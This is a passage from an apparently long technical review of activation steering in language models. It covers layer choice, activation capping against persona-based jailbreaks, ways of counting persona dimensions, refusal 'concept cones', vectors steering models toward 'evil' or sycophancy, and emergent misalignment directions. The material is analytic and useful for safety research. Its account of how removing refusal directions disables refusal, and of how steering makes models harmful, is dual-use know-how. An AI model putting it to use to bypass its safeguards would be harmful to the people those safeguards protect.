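The difference between families seems to persist as model size changes. Qwen2.5-7B responds best at a greater relative depth than Llama 3.1 8B. Herbster and colleagues also find that Qwen peaks later than Llama, though both families peak earlier in those results. They conclude that a layer chosen for one architecture does not carry over to another and that each model needs its own sweep.

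### Activation capping and its layer search

Lu and colleagues found their best layers much later in the same 70B model. They used activation capping, which keeps the projection onto the Assistant Axis from falling below a floor. They applied it at every token across a window of adjacent layers, with a separate axis and presumably a separate floor for each layer.

In their search, Lu and colleagues varied the window's centre, its width and the floor, which they set at the 1st, 25th, 50th or 75th percentile of the recorded projections.

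| | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 64 | 80 |
| Spacing between window centres | 2 | 4 |
| Window widths tried | 4, 8, 16 | 8, 16, 24 |
| Best window | 46 to 53 | 56 to 71 |
| Best window as relative depth | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.89 |
| Best floor | 25th percentile | 25th percentile |

For each setting, Lu and colleagues measured the drop in harmful answers on 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts and the change in score on four benchmarks: IFEval (instruction following), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8k (arithmetic word problems) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). The best settings cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark performance, and a few settings slightly improved some scores. The unsteered models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these prompts, so more than a quarter of the attempts would still succeed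 after a cut of that size. The reduction may also be slightly overstated, because they appear to have chosen the settings on the same prompts and benchmarks that they report. Capping with the chosen settings also reduced harmful behaviour in replays of several long conversations.

Lu and colleagues report that they had to cap several layers at once to see a useful effect. They don't explain why, but it may be because each layer adds to the residual stream, so later layers can undo the correction. Suppose the floor is 10 and, under a harmful role prompt, each layer after 56 writes −1 along the axis. A cap at layer 56 alone holds the projection at 10 there, but by layer 71 it has fallen to −5. Capping all sixteen layers from 56 to 71 keeps it at 10. The need for several layers may not be general, though. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026)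 uses caps and floors on a model's reasoning at layer 35 alone.

The two windows provide a small test of the rules. Qwen's window is centred at layer 49.5. In an 80-layer model, the centre would be 49.5 if the index stayed the same, about 62 if the relative depth stayed the same, and 65.5 if the distance from the output stayed the same. Llama's best window is centred at 63.5, which is evidence against the same-index rule. It cannot distinguish between the other two rules, because their predictions differ by less than the grid spacing. The comparison is also limited because the models come from different families.

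### Why 40% and 70 to 89% can both be right

In Llama 3.3 70B, one kind of steering works best at 29% to 40% of the model's depth and another at 70% to 89%. Both ranges come from the same model, so neither size nor model family can explain the gap.

The studies measured different behaviours. Ali and colleagues measured which option a model picks in a multiple-choice question about a harmful request, Herbster and colleagues measured honesty and compassion, and Lu and colleagues wanted the model to stay the default assistant when prompted to be someone else. The studies also used different criteria to choose layers. A sweep for the largest change in behaviour will pick a layer where the model is easy to disturb, and Herbster and colleagues guarded only against incoherent text. Lu and colleagues added up the losses on four benchmarks and looked for the best trade-off, so a window in the middle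 of the model might cut harmful answers just as much and still be rejected because it does more damage to arithmetic or general knowledge. Editing late layers might do less damage because the model has already done most of the work on the question by then, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Before they tried capping, Lu and colleagues steered these models by adding the Assistant Axis at a middle layer, which significantly reduced harmful answers. The late capping windows therefore don't mean that the models use the axis only in late layers.

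Herbster and colleagues' results make it less likely that the difference arises because capping is selective, leaving activations above the floor alone. Two of their three methods are also selective, editing a token only if its projection falls on the wrong side of a boundary. One of these then moves the projection to a fixed target, much as a floor does. Both methods peaked at layer 29 for compassion in Llama 3.3 70B, the same layer as plain addition. The main remaining differences are the behaviour, the criterion and the number of layers edited at once. Testing single-layer steering and capping windows on the same trait and benchmarks would show which matters most.

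### Proportional remapping as a convention

Many studies that cover several models choose layers in advance by relative depth. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, steered Big Five personas at layers 8 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and used the same relative band, 25% to 47% of the depth, in other models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reads and steers every model at about 44% of its depth. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) takes activations at 75%, which is layer 27 in Qwen2.5-3B and layer 21 in Qwen2.5-7B. Cui and Chen recommend the middle third. These fractions differ enough that they would put the chosen layer of an 80-layer model anywhere from 20 to 60.

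The fraction of depth at which a probe is placed has little effect on how well it reads a property. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* later checked its layer convention at ten depths. From three eighths of the depth onward, probe scores for truthfulness, sentiment and familiarity with a question's subject changed by at most 0.04, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Qwen and Gemma, the best layers were slightly deeper than the chosen ones, but using the chosen layers lowered the score by less than 0.005 on average.

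Steering is much more sensitive to the choice of layer, so the convention for choosing layers can affect a study's conclusions. In Li and colleagues' experiments, steering personas led to unsafe answers 62% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, 11% in Gemma 3 27B, 9% in Qwen3.5-9B and 4% in Qwen3.5-27B. They interpret this as a difference in how vulnerable the architectures are. But they steered at 25% to 47% of model depth, which covers part of the range where Llama 3.1 8B responds best, while the best layers found in Qwen models lie at 50% or later. They also used unit vectors with the same coefficient in every model, so the strength of steering relative to the residual stream probably varied. Some of the gap may come from steering Qwen at the wrong layers or too weakly.

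Researchers sometimes drop the convention after seeing results. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models recover mid-answer from steering, the researchers planned to steer every model at 60% of its depth. In Llama 3.3 70B, steering at layer 33 (41%) gave better answers than the planned layer 50, so they switched to it. In Gemma 2 27B, feature dictionaries existed for only three layers, and they settled on layer 22 (48%). They acknowledge that choosing layers after seeing the results could bias the study. Still, layer 33 is close to the range that Herbster and colleagues found in the same model.

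*Can abstract concepts from LLM improve SLM performance?* (2025) uses the same-index rule, adding each steering vector from a large model to the layer with the same number in a small model. If the models differ in depth, layers without a counterpart receive no vector. The method improved performance, and the study leaves finding a better mapping to future work.

### Which rule fits best

The table sets the layers found by single-layer steering in larger models against what each rule predicts from a smaller one.

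| Smaller model and its best layer | Larger model | Same index | Same relative depth | Same distance from output | Best layer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 13 of 32 | Llama 2 13B, 40 layers | 13 | 16 | 21 | 14 to 15 |
| Llama 2 7B, 13 of 32 | Llama 2 70B, 80 layers | 13 | 32 to 33 | 61 | about 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 of 32 | Llama 3.3 70B, 80 layers | 16 | 40 | 64 | 23 to 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 20 of 28 | Qwen3.6-27B, 64 layers | 20 | 46 | 56 | 32 |

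Distance from the output predicts the best layer worst in every row, missing by 24 layers or more in the last three, so it is probably the wrong rule for adding a vector at one layer. Relative depth predicts better than the same layer index, but almost entirely because of the second row, which covers one behaviour scored by multiple choice. In the other three rows, the best layer lies between those two predictions. It seems to move deeper as models get deeper, but by less than the proportional rule predicts. For a trait that peaks at layer 20 of 28, that rule's guess of layer 57 in a deeper model would therefore be too late. The last two rows compare results from different studies, so this pattern could disappear in a test that used the same traits, the same method and one model family.

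Even where the best layer falls at a similar relative depth across models, relative depth only narrows it to a range. Wang and colleagues found that the best layer for steering emotions was between 0.48 and 0.74 of the depth in three models of different architectures. In an 80-layer model, this range covers layers 38 to 59, and all of Herbster and colleagues' best layers for Llama 3.3 70B lie outside it. The best layer also depends on the prompt. *Where to Steer* found that the best layer for individual inputs differed from the fixed layer used for all inputs by 6.5 layers on average in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Part of that difference must be noise from picking the best of many layers for a single input, but it suggests that the best layer varies too much between prompts for a rule for transferring layers between models to be meaningfully accurate to two or three layers.

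A quick search in the larger model may be more useful than any rule for choosing the layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by $d'$, a measure of how well the activations for a behaviour and its opposite separate, and steers only at the highest-ranked ones. With directions averaged over the response tokens, the top layer gave a median of 89% of the improvement available at the best layer, using 5 steered runs instead of 110, and the top three layers gave a median of 100% with 15 runs. The ranking was less reliable with directions taken from the last token. For Qwen3.5-9B, even the top three layers were then far from the best for corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy. All three models tested have 8 or 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the shortcut works in an 80-layer model, where it would save the most runs.

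## How the number of dimensions is measured

Every layer sweep so far used one direction per layer for each trait and looked for the layer where that direction works best. Two separate questions are whether one direction is enough for a trait and whether wider models use more directions. Papers on these questions often conclude that personas are "low-dimensional", but the term can refer to any of four claims, and each needs its own experiment.

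| Claim | What researchers measure | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One direction is enough to steer one trait | The trait score and the coherence of the text while they steer along a single direction | No single direction brings out the trait in coherent text, at any layer or strength |
| Several independent directions each steer the same trait | The trait score for each direction alone, and whether removing one weakens the others | The extra directions stop working once the original one is gone |
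| Many traits together span few directions | How the variation among many trait vectors divides over perpendicular axes | The variation divides almost evenly, and each new trait adds an axis |
| A trait lies on a curved surface or in a cluster of features | Whether small neighbourhoods of activations have fewer dimensions than the whole set, or how many features respond to the trait | Neighbourhoods have as many dimensions as the whole set, and one feature does as well as the group |

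Here, a feature is one entry in the large dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder. This network represents each activation using only a few of those entries.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what in a language model might count as an individual mind, treats "persona vectors exist" and "persona vectors form a low-dimensional space" as two hypotheses because one can be true when the other is false. For example, each of 240 traits could have a perfect steering direction of its own while the 240 directions have nothing in common.

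### Counting directions by variance

To measure the space that many traits span, researchers collect $n$ trait or role vectors with $d$ coordinates each and usually subtract their average. They then find the principal components, the perpendicular axes along which the vectors vary most. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances along these axes, and let $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ be each axis's share of the total. The explained variance of the first $k$ components is the sum of their shares. The component count is the smallest $k$ that reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$, which Lu and colleagues set at 70%:

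$$k_\tau=\min\Big\{k:\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\ge\tau\Big\}$$

The participation ratio needs no threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The participation ratio equals $K$ when $K$ axes have equal variance and the others have none, and it falls towards 1 as one axis comes to dominate. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) calls it a soft count of the axes that matter. The paper cites earlier work in which that number of leading components typically explained 70 to 80% of the variance, so the participation ratio is often close to the number of components needed to explain 70%.

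The entropy-based effective rank also equals $K$ for $K$ equal variances, but it weights the shares differently:

$$r_H=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Suppose a set of vectors has variances of 6, 2, 1 and 1 along its principal components. The first component explains 60% of the variance and the first two explain 80%, so two components are needed to reach a 70% threshold. The participation ratio is $10^2/(36+4+1+1)=100/42$, or about 2.4. The entropy of the variance shares is 1.09, which gives an effective rank of $e^{1.09}$, or about 3.0.

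*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the entropy-based rank is never smaller than the participation ratio. The gap is widest when many small variances follow the large ones, because entropy is more sensitive to the small ones, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes. The right-hand column below adds 100 axes with a variance of 0.02 each, which together hold a sixth of the total variance.

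| Measure | Variances 6, 2, 1, 1 | The same, plus 100 axes of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Components to reach 70% | 2 | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Effective rank, from variances | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 3.7 | 70 |

Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so using them gives low-variance axes more weight. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) uses singular values and credits its formula to Roy and Vetterli, whom *Connectivity structure* credits for the version with variances. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) use "effective rank" to mean the participation ratio. The effective rank of the same four variances can therefore be 2.4, 3.0 or 3.7, and numbers from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

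The 70% threshold is arbitrary too. In the example, a threshold of 60% gives 1 component, 90% gives 3 and 95% gives 4.

### What distorts the count

The number of vectors limits the result. After centring, $n$ vectors add up to zero, so they span at most $n-1$ dimensions, and 240 traits cannot need more than 239 even in a model with 8,192 coordinates. The estimate is too low well before it reaches that limit. Chun and colleagues show that the usual participation ratio follows, approximately,

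$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac1n+\frac1d+\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

If the true number of dimensions is 50 and the hidden size is 4,096, the formula predicts a measured value of 35 with 120 vectors, 41 with 240 and 47 with 1,000. Hidden size has much less effect, and with 240 vectors, increasing it from 3,584 to 8,192 raises the prediction only from 40.9 to 41.2. The formula assumes that the vectors have similar lengths and that the number of vectors, the hidden size and the true number of dimensions are all large, so it is a poor guide for a set of eight personas.

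Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms in the sums that pair a vector or a coordinate with itself, and their corrected estimator leaves those terms out. They tested it on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The usual estimate rose as they included more sentences, while the corrected one stayed nearly constant. In Lu and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B needed the most components despite having the fewest role vectors (377, against 448 for Gemma and 463 for Qwen). Because a small sample lowers the measured number of dimensions, sample size cannot explain that result.

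Noise pushes the other way. A trait vector is an average over a limited number of responses, and another sample of responses would give a slightly different vector. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which averages a token's activations over many contexts, writes the effect as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{measured}}\approx\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{true}}+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,I$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single sample along each coordinate, $m$ is the number of samples in each average, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The noise adds a little variance along every axis, which raises the participation ratio towards $d$. If noise adds 0.001 along every coordinate in the earlier example, where the variances are 6, 2, 1 and 1, the participation ratio rises from 2.4 to 4.4 in a model with 3,584 coordinates and to 7.9 in one with 8,192. The wider model seems to use almost twice as many dimensions,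 although the traits occupy the same four in both.

One can correct for noise by splitting the responses into two halves, computing a full set of vectors from each, and measuring the covariance between the two sets. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so it cancels on average. Chun and colleagues do the same with two repeated measurements. A single correction factor for all models would not work, because the noise in *Through the Looking Glass* varied by a factor of 700 between random seeds. Noise can also vary within one set of vectors. Lu and colleagues generated 1,200 responses per role and kept any role with at least ten usable ones, so some role vectors could have 120 times as much noise variance as others.

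Centring can change the result even more, because without it the part that all role vectors share dominates the spectrum. Suppose eight vectors each have a common part of length 2 and an individual part of length 1 that is perpendicular to every other part. Their participation ratio is 1.5 without centring and 7 with it. Herrmann and colleagues define their measure on the raw matrix of persona vectors, without centring, and report values between 1.85 and 3.74 for eight reasoning personas such as a planner and a verifier. They warn that building every vector from the same prompt template can lower the rank by itself.

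Centring a set of trait vectors makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice, such as whether "calm" or "agitated" counts as the positive pole. Swapping the poles reverses the vector, which changes the average that centring subtracts. The uncentred result stays the same.

Even a correct count of dimensions is based on variance, which can differ from influence on behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a small part of a steering direction produced nearly all of its effect on the choice of answer letter, and a 70% threshold could easily discard such a part. The percentage also depends on which data the variance is measured in. Lu and colleagues' 70% is a share of the variance among role vectors, but the components of persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in the model's activations on 18,777 ordinary chat responses.

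### Concept cones

Tests of whether several directions steer the same trait measure behaviour instead of variance. The usual framework comes from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, who studied how models refuse harmful requests. They look for $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ such that every non-negative mixture of them controls the behaviour:

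$$\mathcal R_N=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i\ :\ \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

In this formula the $\lambda_i$ are mixing weights, not variances. They cannot be negative, because reversing a direction that strengthens a behaviour would weaken that behaviour. The set is a concept cone, which is a quarter of a plane when $N=2$.

Adding a direction must strengthen the behaviour steadily as the steering strength grows, and removing it must stop the behaviour without changing the model's answers to unrelated prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues turn these two requirements into a training objective and find the $b_i$ by gradient descent. They then test 256 random mixtures from the cone, because mixtures could fail even if every $b_i$ works. The size of the cone is the largest $N$ at which nearly all mixtures still work, so it also depends on the threshold for success.

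The search can also miss a cone that exists. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to how models judge whether simple statements are true. In Qwen2.5-3B, its two-dimensional cone switched 45% of the answers and its four-dimensional cone switched 79%. A four-dimensional cone contains many two-dimensional ones, so a two-dimensional cone that switched more than 45% probably existed. Reported cone sizes therefore reflect what one search found, and a more thorough search might find larger cones.

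Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Removing one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can read one direction and write along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this with two perpendicular refusal directions, each of which became weaker in later layers when they removed the other. They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $u$ and $w$ satisfy it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer:

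$$\cos(h_\ell,u)=\cos(h_\ell^{-w},u)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(h_\ell,w)=\cos(h_\ell^{-u},w)\quad\text{for all }\ell$$

Here $h_\ell^{-w}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ when the researchers remove $w$ throughout the model. In practice they train for approximate equality and check it at the last prompt token.

Larger models seem to support larger refusal cones, and Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream has more room for separate directions. The search also has more numbers to adjust in a wider model, since each $b_i$ has 1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 5,120 in the 14B model. Running the same search for an arbitrary behaviour, such as starting every answer with a particular word, would show how much of the growth in cone size comes from the extra adjustable numbers alone.

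### Curved surfaces

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that treating the assistant persona as one straight direction is probably wrong. Dimension counts based on variance cannot show whether it follows a curve instead. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, although the angle alone gives each point's position. Steering along a straight line would push activations off such a circle.

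Chun and colleagues measure local dimension. Around each point they keep only the neighbours within a chosen radius, compute the corrected participation ratio of that neighbourhood, and average the results over all points. For a circle, the average approaches 1 as the radius shrinks. On artificial data with added noise, their method recovered the true local dimension, while TwoNN, a common method based on the distances to a point's two nearest neighbours, overestimated it considerably. Applying their method to warmth would require activations at many intensities, from barely warm to effusive, because the difference between two averages always gives a straight line, whatever the shape of the points between them.

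### Comparing models of different width

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) is a good example of a matched comparison. It compares three versions of Qwen3-235B: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. Each version received the same 1,000 persona prompts. The study computed the participation ratio at all 94 layers, then repeated the calculation on 60 random subsets, each with 80% of the personas and identical for the three versions. It used the matrix $G$ of inner products between the centred persona vectors:

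$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i G_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}^2}$$

This matrix has 1,000 rows and columns whatever the model's hidden size, so the same calculation works for narrow and wide models. Shifting all the vectors equally, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change the result.

At the last layer, insecure code lowered the participation ratio by about 7 percentage points more than secure code did, but the difference averaged over all layers was only half a point. Chun and colleagues found that dimension in Llama 3 rises towards the middle layers and then falls. A comparison of models with different depths should therefore cover the whole range of relative depth, because the result from one layer of each could depend heavily on which layers were chosen.

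The three versions of Qwen3-235B have the same hidden size, so comparing them can't show how dimensionality changes with hidden size. A comparison between hidden sizes needs the same prompts, questions and judge for every model, and it should include only traits that pass the judge's filter in all of them. Every model also needs the same number of vectors, each averaged over the same number of responses, the same choice about centring, and a split-half correction for noise.

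The measurement also needs a shuffled baseline. Researchers can assign the responses to traits at random, rebuild the vectors and repeat the measurement. If the shuffled vectors also concentrate on a few components, a low dimension count reflects the model's activations in general and is weak evidence about traits. Comparisons between narrow and wide models should then use the gap between the real and shuffled counts. In a related check, Herrmann and colleagues found that projections onto eight random directions predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly about as well as projections onto their eight persona vectors.

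## Whether one direction is enough for one trait

One direction is often enough to steer a trait, as Feng and colleagues found for *careless* in Qwen2.5-7B. One direction can also help monitor a persona, as Lu and colleagues found with the Assistant Axis. But a direction that works may not be the only one, and it may not cover everything people mean by the trait. If a model had ten directions that each made it careless, a researcher who extracted and tested one of them would see the same result as in a model with only one.

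### A derivation of rank-one persona shifts

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical argument that personas are nearly one-dimensional. They imagine adapting a model to a persona by changing its weights, and ask how the activation $h$ at some layer shifts. Their lemma gives the shift as

$$\Delta h=c\,\langle h,\mu\rangle\,\mu+e(h),\qquad \lVert e(h)\rVert\le\beta\lVert h\rVert$$

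Here $\mu$ is the unit-length trait direction, $c$ is a positive constant, $e$ is a remainder, and $\beta$ is small. The first term multiplies $h$ by the matrix $c\,\mu\mu^\top$, which has rank one because every vector it produces lies along $\mu$. Adapting to the persona therefore amplifies the activation's existing component along the trait direction. With $c=0.5$, a projection of 4 becomes 6, a projection of 0 stays the same, and a projection of −4 becomes −6. Ordinary steering instead adds the same vector to every activation.

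The lemma assumes that a small push changes the trait score in proportion to how far it moves the activation along $\mu$, with an error that grows with the square of the push. It also assumes that the adapted model's shift has the form $c\,\langle h,\mu\rangle\,\mu$ plus a remainder no longer than $\beta\lVert h\rVert$. The second assumption is nearly the same as the lemma's conclusion, so the derivation assumes the rank-one form instead of explaining it.

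Even if the assumption holds, the shift may not be close to rank one. The bound on the remainder depends on the length of the whole activation, while the main term depends only on the part along $\mu$. If that part is 5% of the activation's length and $c=1$, the main term is also 5% of the length, and a remainder with $\beta=0.05$ could be just as large.

Ma and colleagues test how stable a personality score is, not whether one direction is enough for a trait. For each Big Five trait, they average activations under a prompt that promotes the trait, one that opposes it, and a neutral one. They project the neutral average onto the line between the other two and use its position to interpolate between the judge's scores at the two ends. For extraversion in Qwen2.5-7B, this score had a standard deviation of 2.5 across ten sets of questions, compared with 15.3 when the judge scored the answers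 directly. Results were similar in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

A stable score gives little evidence about rank, because the projection discards everything that lies off the line. If a persona shifted activations in ten directions, the projection onto one of them could be just as stable. The experiments also change only the prompt, whereas the lemma is about changed weights. A direct test would record $\Delta h$ for many inputs, measure how much of its squared length lies along a single direction, and check whether the shift grows with $\langle h,\mu\rangle$.

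### Three ways to extract "evil"

Extracting the same trait by several methods gives better evidence on whether its direction is unique. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did this for evil in OLMo-3-7B. Its developers have released checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model at this stage doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers gave it text to continue, in three formats:

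- **Description:** a paragraph about a character called Alex, followed by a situation such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet".
- **Dialogue:** a short everyday conversation that stops just before Alex's next turn.
- **Narration:** a neutral scenario to continue as a story, after example stories that establish the character.

Each of the three formats gave its own difference-of-means vector. The cosine similarities between these vectors were all below 0.5, but each vector made the model's text more evil in all three formats. The table shows how much each vector raised the judge's score, which is out of 100 and was about 1 to 2 without steering.

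| Vector extracted from | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
| All three combined | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

All of these gains were statistically significant except the dialogue vector's gain on narration. The choice of judge doesn't explain the low similarities. When the researchers repeated the extraction with a different judge model, vectors from the same format had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 across the two judges, while vectors from different formats stayed between 0.43 and 0.48. Some of the difference between formats may be sampling noise, since only 14% of the dialogue pairs passed the filter for trait and coherence, compared with 72% of the description pairs.

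These numbers are compatible with a single evil direction. Suppose each unit vector is the sum of a part $s$ that all three share and a part specific to its format, and that all these parts are mutually perpendicular. The cosine similarity between any two vectors is then $\lVert s\rVert^2$. At a similarity of 0.45, the shared part has a length of $\sqrt{0.45}\approx0.67$, so steering with any of the three vectors pushes the activation about two thirds as far along the shared direction as a unit vector pointing exactly along it would. That could be enough to explain why all three work. Alternatively, the format-specific parts may also make the model more evil, in which case the trait has several directions.

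The combined vector partly tests these two explanations. Pooling the formats should cancel some of what is specific to each. An equal average of three such vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the shared direction, compared with 0.67 for each vector alone, so it should steer more strongly if only the shared part matters. The combined vector did no better on average than the description vector. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues built it from all the responses that passed the filter, most of which probably came from the description format, so it may lie close to the description vector. Removing the shared part from each vector and steering with the rest would be a cleaner test.

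The vectors also differed in the kinds of evil they produced. The researchers sorted the steered texts by four motives from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, harm after a wounded ego, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure (sadism). Harm as a means to an end was the most common with every vector. The description vector produced more harm from wounded ego, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and hardly any sadism.

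The format differences partly held up in a second model, Apertus-8B, where the similarities were again below 0.5. But the dialogue vector produced more sadism in Apertus, so a format doesn't bring out the same motive in every model. Unlike in OLMo-3-7B, each vector also steered more strongly than the other two in its own format. At least in Apertus, the vectors seem to contain information about the format that affects how well they steer.

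### How early the directions form

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The representations may form even earlier, because the method only works once a model can write coherent text in character. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, whereas steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

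The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. They still steered the finished, instruction-tuned model, though later vectors generally had larger effects. Two vectors with low cosine similarity can therefore steer the same trait, so successful steering is only weak evidence that a researcher has found *the* direction for it. Early vectors don't always transfer, though. In Apertus-8B, evil vectors from before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned model.

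### Removing a persona's directions one at a time

Another way to look for extra directions is to remove the first one and check whether a classifier can still detect the persona. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, did this repeatedly in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Most of their personas are simple instructions, such as using emojis or answering only in Chinese. The closest to a character trait is being frustrated. The procedure has five steps:

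1. They run 350 maths problems through the model, with the persona instruction and with the neutral prompt "You are an assistant", and average one layer's activations over all the input tokens.
2. They train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. Its weights give a direction $w$.
3. They remove that direction from every activation.
4. They train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the classifier does no better than chance (50%).
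5. They treat the space spanned by all the removed directions as the persona's subspace.

The table gives the number of directions removed at layer 20. The last three columns show what remained in Llama 3 8B on held-out examples.

| Persona | Directions removed, Llama 3 8B | Directions removed, Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy of a linear classifier afterwards | Accuracy of nonlinear classifiers afterwards | Share of the difference of means left (by length) |
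|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 22 | 27 | 55% | 74–76% | 25% |
| Capital letters | 22 | 35 | 49% | 71–75% | 16% |
| Indian culture | 20 | 33 | 52% | 69–73% | 16% |
| Chinese | 23 | 36 | 49% | 77–79% | 12% |
| Frustrated | 18 | 28 | 51% | 63–76% | 13% |

The count of 20 to 35 dimensions is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how many directions a persona needs, because the method can count many directions even when two groups differ along only one. In the earlier example, where two groups differ on average by $(2,1)$ but the best classifier uses the direction $(0.02,1)$, that classifier is right about 70% of the time. Removing its direction leaves 89% of the difference of means, so a second classifier can still do slightly better than chance, at about 54%. Removing the difference of means instead would make the two averages identical in one step, and a linear classifier could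 then no longer separate the groups, as long as they have the same spread. The last column fits this explanation, since roughly 20 removals eliminated most of a single difference of means.

After the subspace was removed, nonlinear classifiers still recognised the persona 63% to 79% of the time, so the subspace doesn't contain everything that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. Some of the remaining difference may come from the wording of the instruction, because the averages include the instruction's tokens.

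Malik and ElSherief also tested whether the extra directions change behaviour. They split each activation into the part inside the persona subspace and the rest, and rescaled only the first part:

$$h \leftarrow h_{\text{content}}+\beta\,h_{\text{persona}}$$

Setting $\beta=1$ changes nothing, $\beta=2$ doubles the persona's part and $\beta=-1$ reverses it. Rescaling the subspace this way usually worked better than adding a difference of means. In Qwen2.5-7B, rescaling could lower the score for capital letters by 71% or raise it by 95%, while adding the single vector raised the score by 19% and subtracting it raised the score by 11%. The advantage was smaller for the frustrated persona. In Llama 3 8B, both methods amplified frustration by about 6%, but rescaling suppressed it by 12% and the single vector by only 6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, rescaling suppressed frustration by 53% but failed to amplify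 it, while the single vector amplified it by 27%.

This comparison changes both the method and the number of directions, because one method rescales many directions and the other adds one. An experiment with emojis in Llama 3 8B isolates the number of directions better, since it rescales the first direction alone, then the first two, and so on up to all 22. The average number of emojis was 9.5 with one direction and 13.5 with all 22. The prompt already asked for emojis, which explains some of both counts, but the first direction had most of the effect. Rescaling the later directions also removed more and more information about the content of the answer, so they were less specific to the persona.

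### The misalignment direction

The clearest disagreement about whether one direction is enough concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, becomes harmful on unrelated questions. In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted a difference-of-means direction from each of several models trained on different harmful data sets. They reported that the directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). This suggested that one direction represents misalignment, whatever data produces it.

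Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of training data. They noticed that the data sets with similar directions all consisted of people asking for advice, and added insecure code and code versions of the advice data. For example, a question about taste in music became a request for a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music. They extracted the direction at every layer of Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B.

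| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
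| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

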